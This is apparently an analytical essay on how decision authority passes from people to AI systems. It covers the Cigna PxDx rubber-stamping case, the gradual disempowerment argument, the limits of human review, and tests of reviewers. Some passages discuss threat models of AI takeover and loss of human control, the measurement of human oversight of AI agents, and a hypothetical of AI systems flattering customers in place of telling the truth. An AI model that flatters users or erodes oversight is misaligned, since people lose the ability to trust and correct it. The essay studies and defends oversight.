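# Changing incentives so that people keep decision-making authority as AI spreads

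## Why decisions pass from people to AI systems

Decision-making authority is the power to settle a question so that others act on the answer. Insurers, employers and public agencies now share that power with automated decision systems, software whose scores, rankings or recommendations they use to make decisions about people. Some of these systems apply a fixed list of rules, and others rely on machine learning. Organisations usually let such systems decide in order to save money, work faster or improve accuracy, and give little thought to what happens when thousands of others do the same. Together, these choices could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. Governments and organisations can change the incentives for each replacement through legal duties, workplace rules, liability, insurance,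 taxes, ownership and procurement.

### Formal and real authority

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his company health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal Cigna records and found that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

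Software checked the procedure on each claim against PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), Cigna's list of the procedures it accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged the mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company documents, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in all.

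Cigna told the reporters that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is a lookup list more than ten years old, far from a modern AI model, but if the former employees are right, it was enough to separate the person who signs a decision from the process that makes it.

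*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists terms for this separation. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, such as an office-holder's right to sign, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the paper's example, shareholders hold formal authority over a board of directors that they barely control, and the board may in turn defer to the top executives. Cigna's medical director had formal authority over the blood test, but on the former employees' account, real authority lay with the people at Cigna who had drawn up the list. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California drew much the same distinction in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as a court must at that stage, the judge held that a plan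 which promises a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to decide while a director "pushes the button".

Why would someone with the right to decide let it go? Aghion and Tirole's answer is information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but gains from doing so only if the superior knows enough to choose something better. Their model has the two of them choosing among projects that look identical until someone studies them. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. The superior can then expect

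u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The first term covers cases in which the superior is informed and picks the better project. The second covers cases in which only the subordinate is informed, so the superior approves whatever the subordinate recommends. This is sensible because some projects are bad, and a superior choosing blindly might pick one. The subordinate therefore holds real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, although the organisation chart has not changed.

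How hard the superior studies depends on what the knowledge is worth. The superior stops at the point where

g′(E) = (1 − αe)·B

that is, where a little more study costs as much as it brings in. Aghion and Tirole had people in both seats. Software has no career to advance, and its e and α depend on the developers and on the target they gave it, but the superior's side of the calculation stays the same. Take α = 0.9. With a system that finds an answer half the time (e = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.55B. With one that finds an answer 95% of the time, it is 0.145B. The reward for checking has fallen by almost three quarters, so a rational superior checks less and the system's answer stands more often. The cases in which the system's target and the superior's interest diverge are still there, with fewer people looking for them.

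A heavier workload has the same effect. If the superior has m cases instead of one, and the cost depends on total effort, the condition becomes g′(mE) = (1 − αe)·B. As long as the system's e does not change, the right-hand side is constant and so is total effort, mE. With ten times as many cases, the superior is therefore a tenth as likely to be informed about any one of them. Aghion and Tirole add other causes, including urgency, which leaves no time to investigate, and shared ownership, which tempts each owner to leave the checking to the others.

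In their model, this loss of control is useful because subordinates who expect little interference put more effort into finding good projects. An organisation may therefore do well to keep its managers overloaded. Checking a program less does not make it work harder, so whoever hands a decision to software has to gain in another way, through lower cost, greater speed or better answers.

### Oversight, review and rubber-stamping

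Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor, question, change or stop what an AI system does. It includes audits, the power to switch a system off, and the power to rewrite its rules. It also includes human review, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. The medical director's signature was a review beforehand, and van Terheyden's appeals led to reviews afterwards. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

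Review after the fact resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can still reverse the decision, but doing so is a burden. The superior will therefore reverse only mistakes that are worse than that burden, and smaller ones will stand. In van Terheyden's case, much of the burden fell on the patient, who had to pursue two appeals over a $350 bill.

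Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without judging it. When ProPublica asked about PxDx, the Maryland Insurance Administration wrote that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software" would find it difficult to comply with the state's requirements for an objective and flexible review.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead to rubber-stamping, but plenty of rubber-stamping has other causes. A doctor with 1.2 seconds to review a claim has no time to form a judgement, so the cause is workload, and a smaller caseload might solve the problem. A reviewer with automation bias may defer to the machine even with an hour to spare, so more time alone may change little.

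A reviewer may also have enough time and judge independently, but still be less accurate than the system. Overruling the system would then make the results worse on average, so a conscientious reviewer who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would do best to approve them all. The blood test case was different, because a doctor who read the record could see what a list of codes had missed. As systems improve, more reviewers will be less accurate than the systems they check. Every measure that depends on human review should therefore be judged partly by whether it still works once the system is right more often than the reviewer.

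### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Aghion and Tirole explain how authority moves inside one organisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens when it passes from people to AI systems nearly everywhere. In their scenario, companies, officials and consumers follow their own local incentives, and people lose influence over the system as a whole. This can happen without a rogue machine or a sudden leap in capability.

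The argument starts from the premise that the economy, culture and states now serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They do so partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing between products, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and has money to spend because an employer wanted the shopper's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even destructive ideologies have needed living believers, which limited the damage they could do. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit dependence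 may matter more than the explicit controls. It is also easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including deciding when a calculation is worth making. Employers who can replace workers with software have less to fear from a strike. Households without wages have less to spend, so their purchases have less influence on what companies make. The explicit controls therefore weaken along with the implicit ones. Where institutions already reward conduct that harms people, AI systems may collect those rewards more efficiently than people have.

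The three systems can restrain one another, as when states regulate markets and public opinion limits what states do, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same channels just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their economic power to shape government policy and public attitudes. Fixing a weakness in one system can also move it to another. A government that supports people who lose their jobs to automation protects their income but gains leverage over them. And because all three systems have incentives to adopt AI, the one people turn to for help is probably also becoming less dependent on them.

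Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps more so than now, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs such as land and energy because they must compete with AI systems that use them more productively. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe and might end in human extinction.

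Human institutions could keep their outward forms for a long time. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what the existing law was. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as formal authority that persists after effective influence has gone, and counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes an earlier stage in which teams of people and AI assistants will compete with people who work alone, before AI systems compete with people directly. If these teams win on efficiency but their output departs from the values of the people they displace, the character of important work will change even though every team still includes a person.

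Several of these ideas are older. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) warned that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe as they lost the ability to steer society. He later explained in the comments that the essay focuses on this stage because it is the last at which anyone could still act. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a gradual handover of control, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote as matching their own scenario. In that passage, companies automate internally to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster, until they form a closed "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect people.

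### What pushes organisations and states towards AI

Whether these steps hold together is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanism. The underlying incentives are easier to observe. Kulveit and colleagues name four for the economy.

The first reason is competition. If AI systems make faster and better decisions about investment, supply and prices, a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind a rival that gives up control. AI systems are also easier to scale. Each human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy software for the price of computing power, run it around the clock and update every copy at once. Investors therefore prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

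The third pressure is a difference in regulation. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, and in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues saw few equivalent costs for AI. Legislators control this pressure more directly than the others, because they wrote the rules for employing people and can write similar ones for using AI.

The last cause is falling investment in human skill. Once a task looks likely to go to machines, companies stop training people for it and students stop choosing it, often well before the machines can do the work. This makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling. It also makes human review more expensive, because a reviewer who has never done the work needs longer to become informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, g(E) rises, E falls, and more real authority passes to the system.

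States face three pressures of their own. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may lose ground to a rival that relies on AI. States also want cheaper and more consistent administration than officials with limited hours can provide. Finally, leaders want control, and human officials can weaken it by taking bribes, building power bases or refusing instructions on grounds of conscience. AI systems do none of these things so long as someone controls them. Human discretion is one of the things that protects citizens, but a government that wants obedience may adopt AI mainly to remove it, whereas a company may regard its loss as a side effect of automation.

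### Remedies and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups, and state plainly that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

The first proposal is to track AI's share of gross domestic product separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, AI's role in legal processes and policymaking, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that people create.

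A second group of measures would limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own or which markets they may enter, and tax AI revenues progressively to pay for human participation in important sectors. This group also includes social norms against overly autonomous AI.

The third group of measures would strengthen people's control through faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI outputs be understandable, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests as fast as the systems around them operate. More direct control is not always an improvement in their view, because a state that follows its voters more closely is also more affected by whatever shapes the voters' opinions.

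The fourth group is research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests even when each AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues warn most strongly about the limits in the second group. These limits usually require giving up something of value, and the more they require, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, since the countries with the strongest economies may then be the ones whose people have the least influence. The researchers expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones, until something more durable is in place.

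A company that cares only about money will evade a rule by letting a system decide whenever V is greater than p × F, where V is what it gains in a year by doing so, p is the chance that a regulator catches it, and F is the penalty. Better systems raise V, while p and F stay the same unless inspectors and legislators change them. If the rule requires human review, p may be low from the start, because a signed refusal looks the same whether or not anyone opened the file.

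## Choosing which decisions people should keep

A company can gain by letting a system make decisions. If the system is more accurate than the person it replaces, patients, borrowers and benefit claimants gain too, so they also lose something under any rule that keeps the person in charge.

### The accuracy cost of human involvement

Medical diagnosis gives an idea of how large that loss can be. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors. One asks the patient questions, another orders tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions, until they agree on a diagnosis. The system starts with only a short description of the complaint and has to ask for everything else.

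Microsoft's diagnostic AI correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, the AI scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%. The tests the AI ordered cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as those the physicians chose.

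The physicians could consult reference works, but each worked alone. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that the hard cases would normally go to specialists or whole teams, and no specialists took part. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the consultations were written simulations, in which a program could invent a plausible answer when the patient's file had none. The study measured correct diagnoses but did not track patient outcomes. Specialists would probably have narrowed the gap on the hard cases. But the gap was still more than 33 percentage points on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work.

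Most of this accuracy came from the underlying model. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose model, got 78.9% of the hard cases right with only a short prompt. A hospital or insurer could therefore be tempted to replace a doctor's judgement even without a specialised medical product. An earlier study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

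Microsoft's figures compare a system alone with doctors alone, but human review combines the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and found that on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments are older than today's models, but the same thing can still happen, as simple arithmetic shows.

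Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share r of its errors, but also replaces a share s of its right answers with wrong ones. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

which is higher than a only if

r/s > a/(1 − a)

At MAI-DxO's accuracy of 83.2%, the right-hand side is about 5, so a reviewer must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 99. A reviewer who corrects half of that system's errors would still make the results worse if they spoiled more than about one in 200 of its right answers. Reviewers can improve the results without being more accurate than the system overall, but they have to know which of its answers to distrust.

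### Whether delegation is harmful

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson objects to their assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI, which reliably pursues what the people it serves want, could do better on all three counts and give people more effective control over events. Davidson thinks withholding decisions from such systems could be a grave mistake.

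Losing wages would not necessarily end people's influence either. People would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he expects economic power to become far more concentrated. But he doubts that everyone, including heads of government and the owners of AI companies, would lose it.

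He also thinks much of the work on this problem can wait. A gradual loss of influence would leave time to study the problem as it appeared, with help from AI, whereas an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be impossible to stop by the time it becomes visible. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that their choices were leading to disaster, and they would be few enough to agree on how to avoid it.

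A warning may not be enough if each leader still does better by handing over decisions. Suppose that 20 companies can each gain 10 a year by handing over certain decisions, and that each handover costs each of the 20 companies 1 a year, perhaps because it weakens courts or customers they all depend on. A loyal adviser will truthfully tell its company that handing over leaves it 9 better off, whatever the others do. If all 20 follow this advice, each gains 10 but loses 20, which leaves it 10 a year worse off than if none had.

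Davidson answers that leaders can cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. If the 20 companies agree to hold back, one that breaks the agreement gains 9 in the first year, but loses 10 in every later year once the others respond by handing over decisions too. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if the company values next year's money at at least about 47% of this year's, which is an easy condition to meet. But if the others take five years to notice, the threshold rises to about 86%, and a company under pressure for quick returns may fall below it.

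Arguing against his own view, Davidson describes how this kind of checking could fail between countries. To confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would have to inspect its training data and code, and the other country might refuse for fear of giving away secrets. He also imagines companies that stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the company look bad. Davidson found this opposing case more convincing than he had expected. He still guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

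Jan Kulveit, replying below Davidson's post, asks whom the AI systems would be loyal to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they serve a particular person, such as a president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship. Kulveit draws a comparison with Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded. That weakens the comparison as an account of how rulers lose power, but the tax authority still shows that formal authority can long outlast real authority.

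*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic than either. It treats loss of human control as the default outcome even if every AI system faithfully serves its user and developer, because people would keep voluntarily giving these systems more power.

Davidson's position depends on AI whose loyalty people can verify, leaders who want to hear the truth, and some means of taking decisions back once problems appear. His critics have to assume that competition will override the interests of powerful people who can see what is happening. Nobody has shown that either set of assumptions holds. Someone designing rules now can still use the two sides' shared expectation that power could become concentrated. Waiting for problems to appear is sensible only for decisions that people can still take back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a realistic way to take decisions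 back depends on effective decision rights, alternatives to the systems in use, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

### Two reasons for human authority

One reason to let a person decide is that the results may be better, because the person may know something the system doesn't or notice that a case is unusual. This reason weakens as systems improve, and for a given reviewer it disappears once a/(1 − a) exceeds r/s.

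The other reason to leave a decision to people would apply even if the system never made a mistake. If a program could predict every ballot in an election, cancelling the vote would still be wrong, because voting gives the winner the right to govern and gives voters an occasion to change their minds. Similarly, someone who loses a benefit should be able to demand reasons from an official with the power to restore it. A society may also decide that a rule is unfair even though a machine has applied it flawlessly. Greater accuracy does not secure legitimacy or the ability to contest decisions and change course, because these depend on who holds authority.

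This second reason does not require a person to check every case. A person who signs a refusal after 1.2 seconds adds no legitimacy to it. People need the power to write and repeal the rules, hear appeals and switch the system off. If they have that power, many individual cases can go through without them. In diagnosis, patients mostly want the right answer, and few would accept 47 more errors per 100 hard cases to have a human make the diagnosis. Patients can still decide whether to have the treatment.

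### Five tests for a decision

Whether people should keep a decision depends partly on whether it can be reversed in time, and without more expense or effort than the affected person can bear. Many patients in Nick van Terheyden's position would have given up before the second appeal. Irreversible decisions should face a delay or a second opinion before they take effect. They do not automatically belong to people, though, since accuracy matters most where nobody can repair a mistake.

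The case for keeping a human decision-maker is stronger when a decision involves coercion or the loss of rights. Anyone the state detains, fines or cuts off from public services should be able to get an answer from an official who is accountable to a court or to voters. An AI system's low error rate is a reason to let that official use its advice, but it doesn't make the system accountable.

It also matters whether a decision sets the rules for later ones, because an error in a rule recurs in every case the rule covers. People have time to study rules. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, signing refusals, and they could have spent that time studying the list that produced the refusals.

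Some decisions affect who holds power, such as those about elections, senior appointments, command of the police and the rules for overseeing AI. Whoever benefits from such a decision may be able to block its reversal, so a mistake can remain in place after the people who would have corrected it are gone.

Finally, it matters whether a delegation would be hard to undo if many organizations made it. A bank that regrets automating its lending can hire loan officers from other banks, but not if every bank has dismissed them and nobody has trained new ones. No single bank has much reason to consider this, so a regulator has to.

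### Four cases

| Test | Spam filtering | Loan refusal | Benefits sanction | Military strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes, if the user can open the spam folder | Usually, if other lenders judge independently | The money is, but an eviction may not be | No |
| Coerces or removes rights? | No | Not normally | Yes | Yes |
| Sets rules for later decisions? | No | The lending criteria do | The sanctions policy does | It can set a precedent |
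| Affects who holds power? | Only at very large scale | Little in a single case | It adds to the state's hold over claimants | Yes |
| Hard to undo in bulk? | No | Yes, if most lenders rely on the same few systems | Yes, if the agency loses its caseworkers | Yes |
| Who should decide? | The system | The system, with people setting criteria and hearing appeals | A person, for any cut | A person |

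People can leave spam filtering to software, with a partial exception for any provider that handles most of a country's email. A change in that provider's filter could bury one party's campaign messages, so people should control the filter's rules, though nobody needs to read each message.

The case for having a person decide whether to refuse a loan depends mainly on whether that improves results. If a system predicts repayment more accurately than a loan officer, an officer who overrules it at random will refuse some good borrowers and lend to others who cannot repay. The applicant still needs reasons and an appeal to someone who can change the decision. The larger danger is that most lenders come to use the same system, so that one wrong score shuts an applicant out of all of them. A regulator could prevent this by keeping lenders' methods different, but reviewers inside each bank could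 not.

A benefits sanction, such as stopping payments to someone who missed an appointment, takes away money the person may need for food and rent. The agency can repay it later, but repayment does not undo an eviction. Still, an AI system could be more accurate than the officials, and requiring a person to decide would then leave some claimants worse off. One way to reduce that harm is to let the system grant or restore payments on its own but allow only an official to cut them. The official would see the system's advice and have to give reasons for the cut. Errors in the claimant's favour would cost public money, which is easier to bear than a missed rent payment.

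The decision to launch a military strike meets every test for human authority. Greater accuracy could save lives, which is a good reason to let AI systems identify targets and warn of nearby civilians, but the decision to kill should still belong to someone who can be held accountable for it. Soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that no longer needed them would be free of that restraint at home and abroad. There may be no time for a person to respond to an incoming missile, so commanders have to decide beforehand where and when a defence system may fire. States will be reluctant to accept such limits if their rivals don't, so agreements between them are important.

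### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has since 2019 linked human involvement in federal decisions to what is at stake. Before putting a system into use, a department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The score places the system at one of four levels. In the directive's 2023 text, they worked as follows:

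| Level | Likely impact | How lasting | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
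| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) also recommends matching oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high.

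Under the Government of Canada's current *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only assist a decision, even when an officer makes the final one. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign off. The directive also covers simple lists of rules if people used their own judgement to write them. A federal department that used a list like Cigna's would probably have to comply.

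Of the four cases above, the directive covers only the benefits sanction. The guide excludes spam filters and includes systems that recommend approving or denying benefits. Private lenders are not federal departments. Legally, neither are the Canadian Armed Forces, although the Department of National Defence is. The directive also excludes systems that support policy decisions, and for these the guide only recommends that departments consider complying voluntarily. The test about rules for later decisions therefore has little force in Canada.

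Under the 2023 wording, a department might argue that it can repay even the benefits sanction if it is short, rate the system at Level II and let it cut payments without human involvement. The senior official in charge of the programme is also responsible for completing the questionnaire, and a lower score saves that official money and trouble. The department must publish the result, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But each assessment covers one system, so no department has to ask whether the government as a whole could still manage without its automated systems.

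At Levels III and IV, requiring a human decision will reduce accuracy if the system outperforms the official and the official cannot tell which of its outputs to distrust. The requirement then has to be justified by legitimacy and the ability to contest the decision, and it secures those only if the official really decides. The Government of Canada's consultation draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record when people override a system and use those records to find problems. If a department has no overrides on record, its system might be excellent or its officials might have stopped checking its outputs, and the department would need more than the count to find out which.

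## Measuring who actually decides

An organisation's rules show who has formal authority over a decision. To find out who has real authority, an auditor has to follow cases through the process, starting with the choices people made before any case arrived.

### Auditing one decision process

The auditor first finds out who chose the options open to a reviewer, who set the score at which the system recommends refusal, and what happens if nobody acts. These choices can settle thousands of cases at once. At Cigna, according to ProPublica, a team led by Alan Muney created the PxDx list. In 2014 officials considered adding a test for nerve damage that Cigna had paid for without review. They estimated that adding it would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year, and they added it. An auditor who only timed the doctors' signatures would have missed that decision. Cigna (2023) replies that the software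 compares billing codes with its published coverage policies, and only after treatment. Publishing the policies lets outsiders criticise them, but it doesn't give the doctors who sign refusals any say over them.

The auditor then measures the time spent on each case, because an average such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds can mislead. A doctor who studies one file in a hundred for two minutes and instantly signs the other 99 has the same average. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, also recommends tracking the length of the queue. What managers reward also matters. Cigna, which saved money by keeping reviews short, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

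Many procedures ask reviewers for a reason only when they disagree with the system, which makes agreeing less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason either way and auditing a sample of the agreements. The same reason pasted into hundreds of files suggests rubber-stamping, but varied reasons are weaker evidence of careful review than they used to be, because a reviewer can have a chatbot write them.

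Finally, the auditor checks what happened after a reviewer overrode the system. A manager may have reversed the override, or the system may have repeated the recommendation a week later. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve control but weaken it in practice, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. Appeals are a poor substitute for this check. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again.

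The people affected may be unable to prove that software was involved. Six patients sued Cigna over PxDx, but in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that three of them could not pursue the claims about the software. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that these three had received none. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. The judge let the central claim go ahead, reasoning that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In August 2026 lawyers were still questioning witnesses, and the two sides proposed to keep filing arguments about whether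 the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected until March 2027.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is easy to collect because most software already logs it. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. One reviewer corrects all 200. Another overrides 200 decisions at random, which corrects only about four errors and introduces about 196 new ones. Both reviewers have an override rate of 2%, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves about 392, almost twice as many as the system made alone.

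In the notation used earlier, where a is the system's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils,

override rate = (1 − a)r + as

For a yes-or-no decision, r is the detection rate. Even an auditor who knows a cannot work out both r and s from one equation. A legal minimum override rate could therefore do harm, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting cases at random.

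An override rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. This conclusion requires a large enough sample, because a system with a 2% error rate has more than a one-in-three chance of getting 50 cases in a row right. That chance falls below 5% only after about 150 cases.

Good review can also hide how bad a system is, which *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. In the paper's example, a system is right in 66.7% of cases, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors without spoiling any right answers, which brings accuracy to 90%. A manager who sees only the 90% may decide that the system no longer needs reviewers, but removing them would drop accuracy back to 66.7%. The organisation should therefore save the system's original answer in every case and score it separately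 from the final decision.

The same arithmetic shows how much review is needed to reach a target accuracy. In another of Azevedo's examples, a system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the organisation wants 80% accuracy. Reviewers must then check at least 85% of the outputs. If they caught only 30% of errors, checking every output would raise accuracy to 68.5%. An organisation therefore can't work out how much human review it needs until it has measured the detection rate.

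### Testing reviewers with known errors

An auditor can measure the detection rate with a seeded-error test, by mixing, say, 100 recommendations known to be wrong into the ordinary cases, in the same format and at random times. Reviewers may know that tests take place, but they must not be able to tell which cases are tests. Someone also has to stop any approved test case before it affects a real person.

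If reviewers catch 30 of the 100, the estimated detection rate is 30%. Luck plays a part in a sample of this size. With p as the share caught, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an office catches 30 out of 100 planted errors, the interval for its true catch rate is roughly 22% to 40%. If the same office caught 40 out of 100 a year later, the improvement could easily be chance. Halving the width of the interval takes about 400 planted errors.

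The errors also have to be spread over many cases. If a system has a 2% error rate, adding 100 errors to 10,000 of its cases raises the share of wrong recommendations to about 3%. Adding them to 500 cases raises it to 18%, and reviewers would soon notice and check harder than usual.

The auditor should also include recommendations known to be right, to see how many the reviewers wrongly overturn. If a system is 98% accurate, reviewers who catch 30% of its errors improve the results only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its right answers. To be reasonably sure that they stay below that limit, the auditor would need to see them overturn none of about 500 known-right cases. At 99.5% accuracy, the limit is 0.15% and the auditor would need about 2,000 cases. As the system improves, the auditor therefore needs more cases to show that review helps, and the benefit itself becomes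 more doubtful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had run.

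For this task, adding step-by-step human approval to the automated check would have made almost no difference. The testers blocked only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify approving commands automatically by default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment and might have taken more care with their own files. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it shows how often people and software caught those but not how often each would have blocked safe ones. Still, the differences are large, and a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain by the setting alone.

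A low detection rate can have several causes. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, error detection depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the reviewer is and how well the available interventions work. An auditor can separate some of these causes by repeating the test without a time limit, or by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. If removing the time limit raises the rate from 30% to 80%, the main problem is workload.

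Tests that plant errors for reviewers to find can only use errors that somebody has already recognised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems also make mistakes that people cannot reliably catch by looking at outputs, so these tests probably overstate how many real errors reviewers find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, a weakness that running the test in reviewers' normal work helps to address.

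The test also depends on an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides what counts as an error. The refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test was correct according to Cigna's list but wrong according to his medical record. A doctor who caught every departure from the list would have a detection rate of 100% and would still have refused the claim. A seeded-error test can show whether reviewers apply the criteria, but an auditor needs other evidence to find out who set them.

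### How people supervise AI agents

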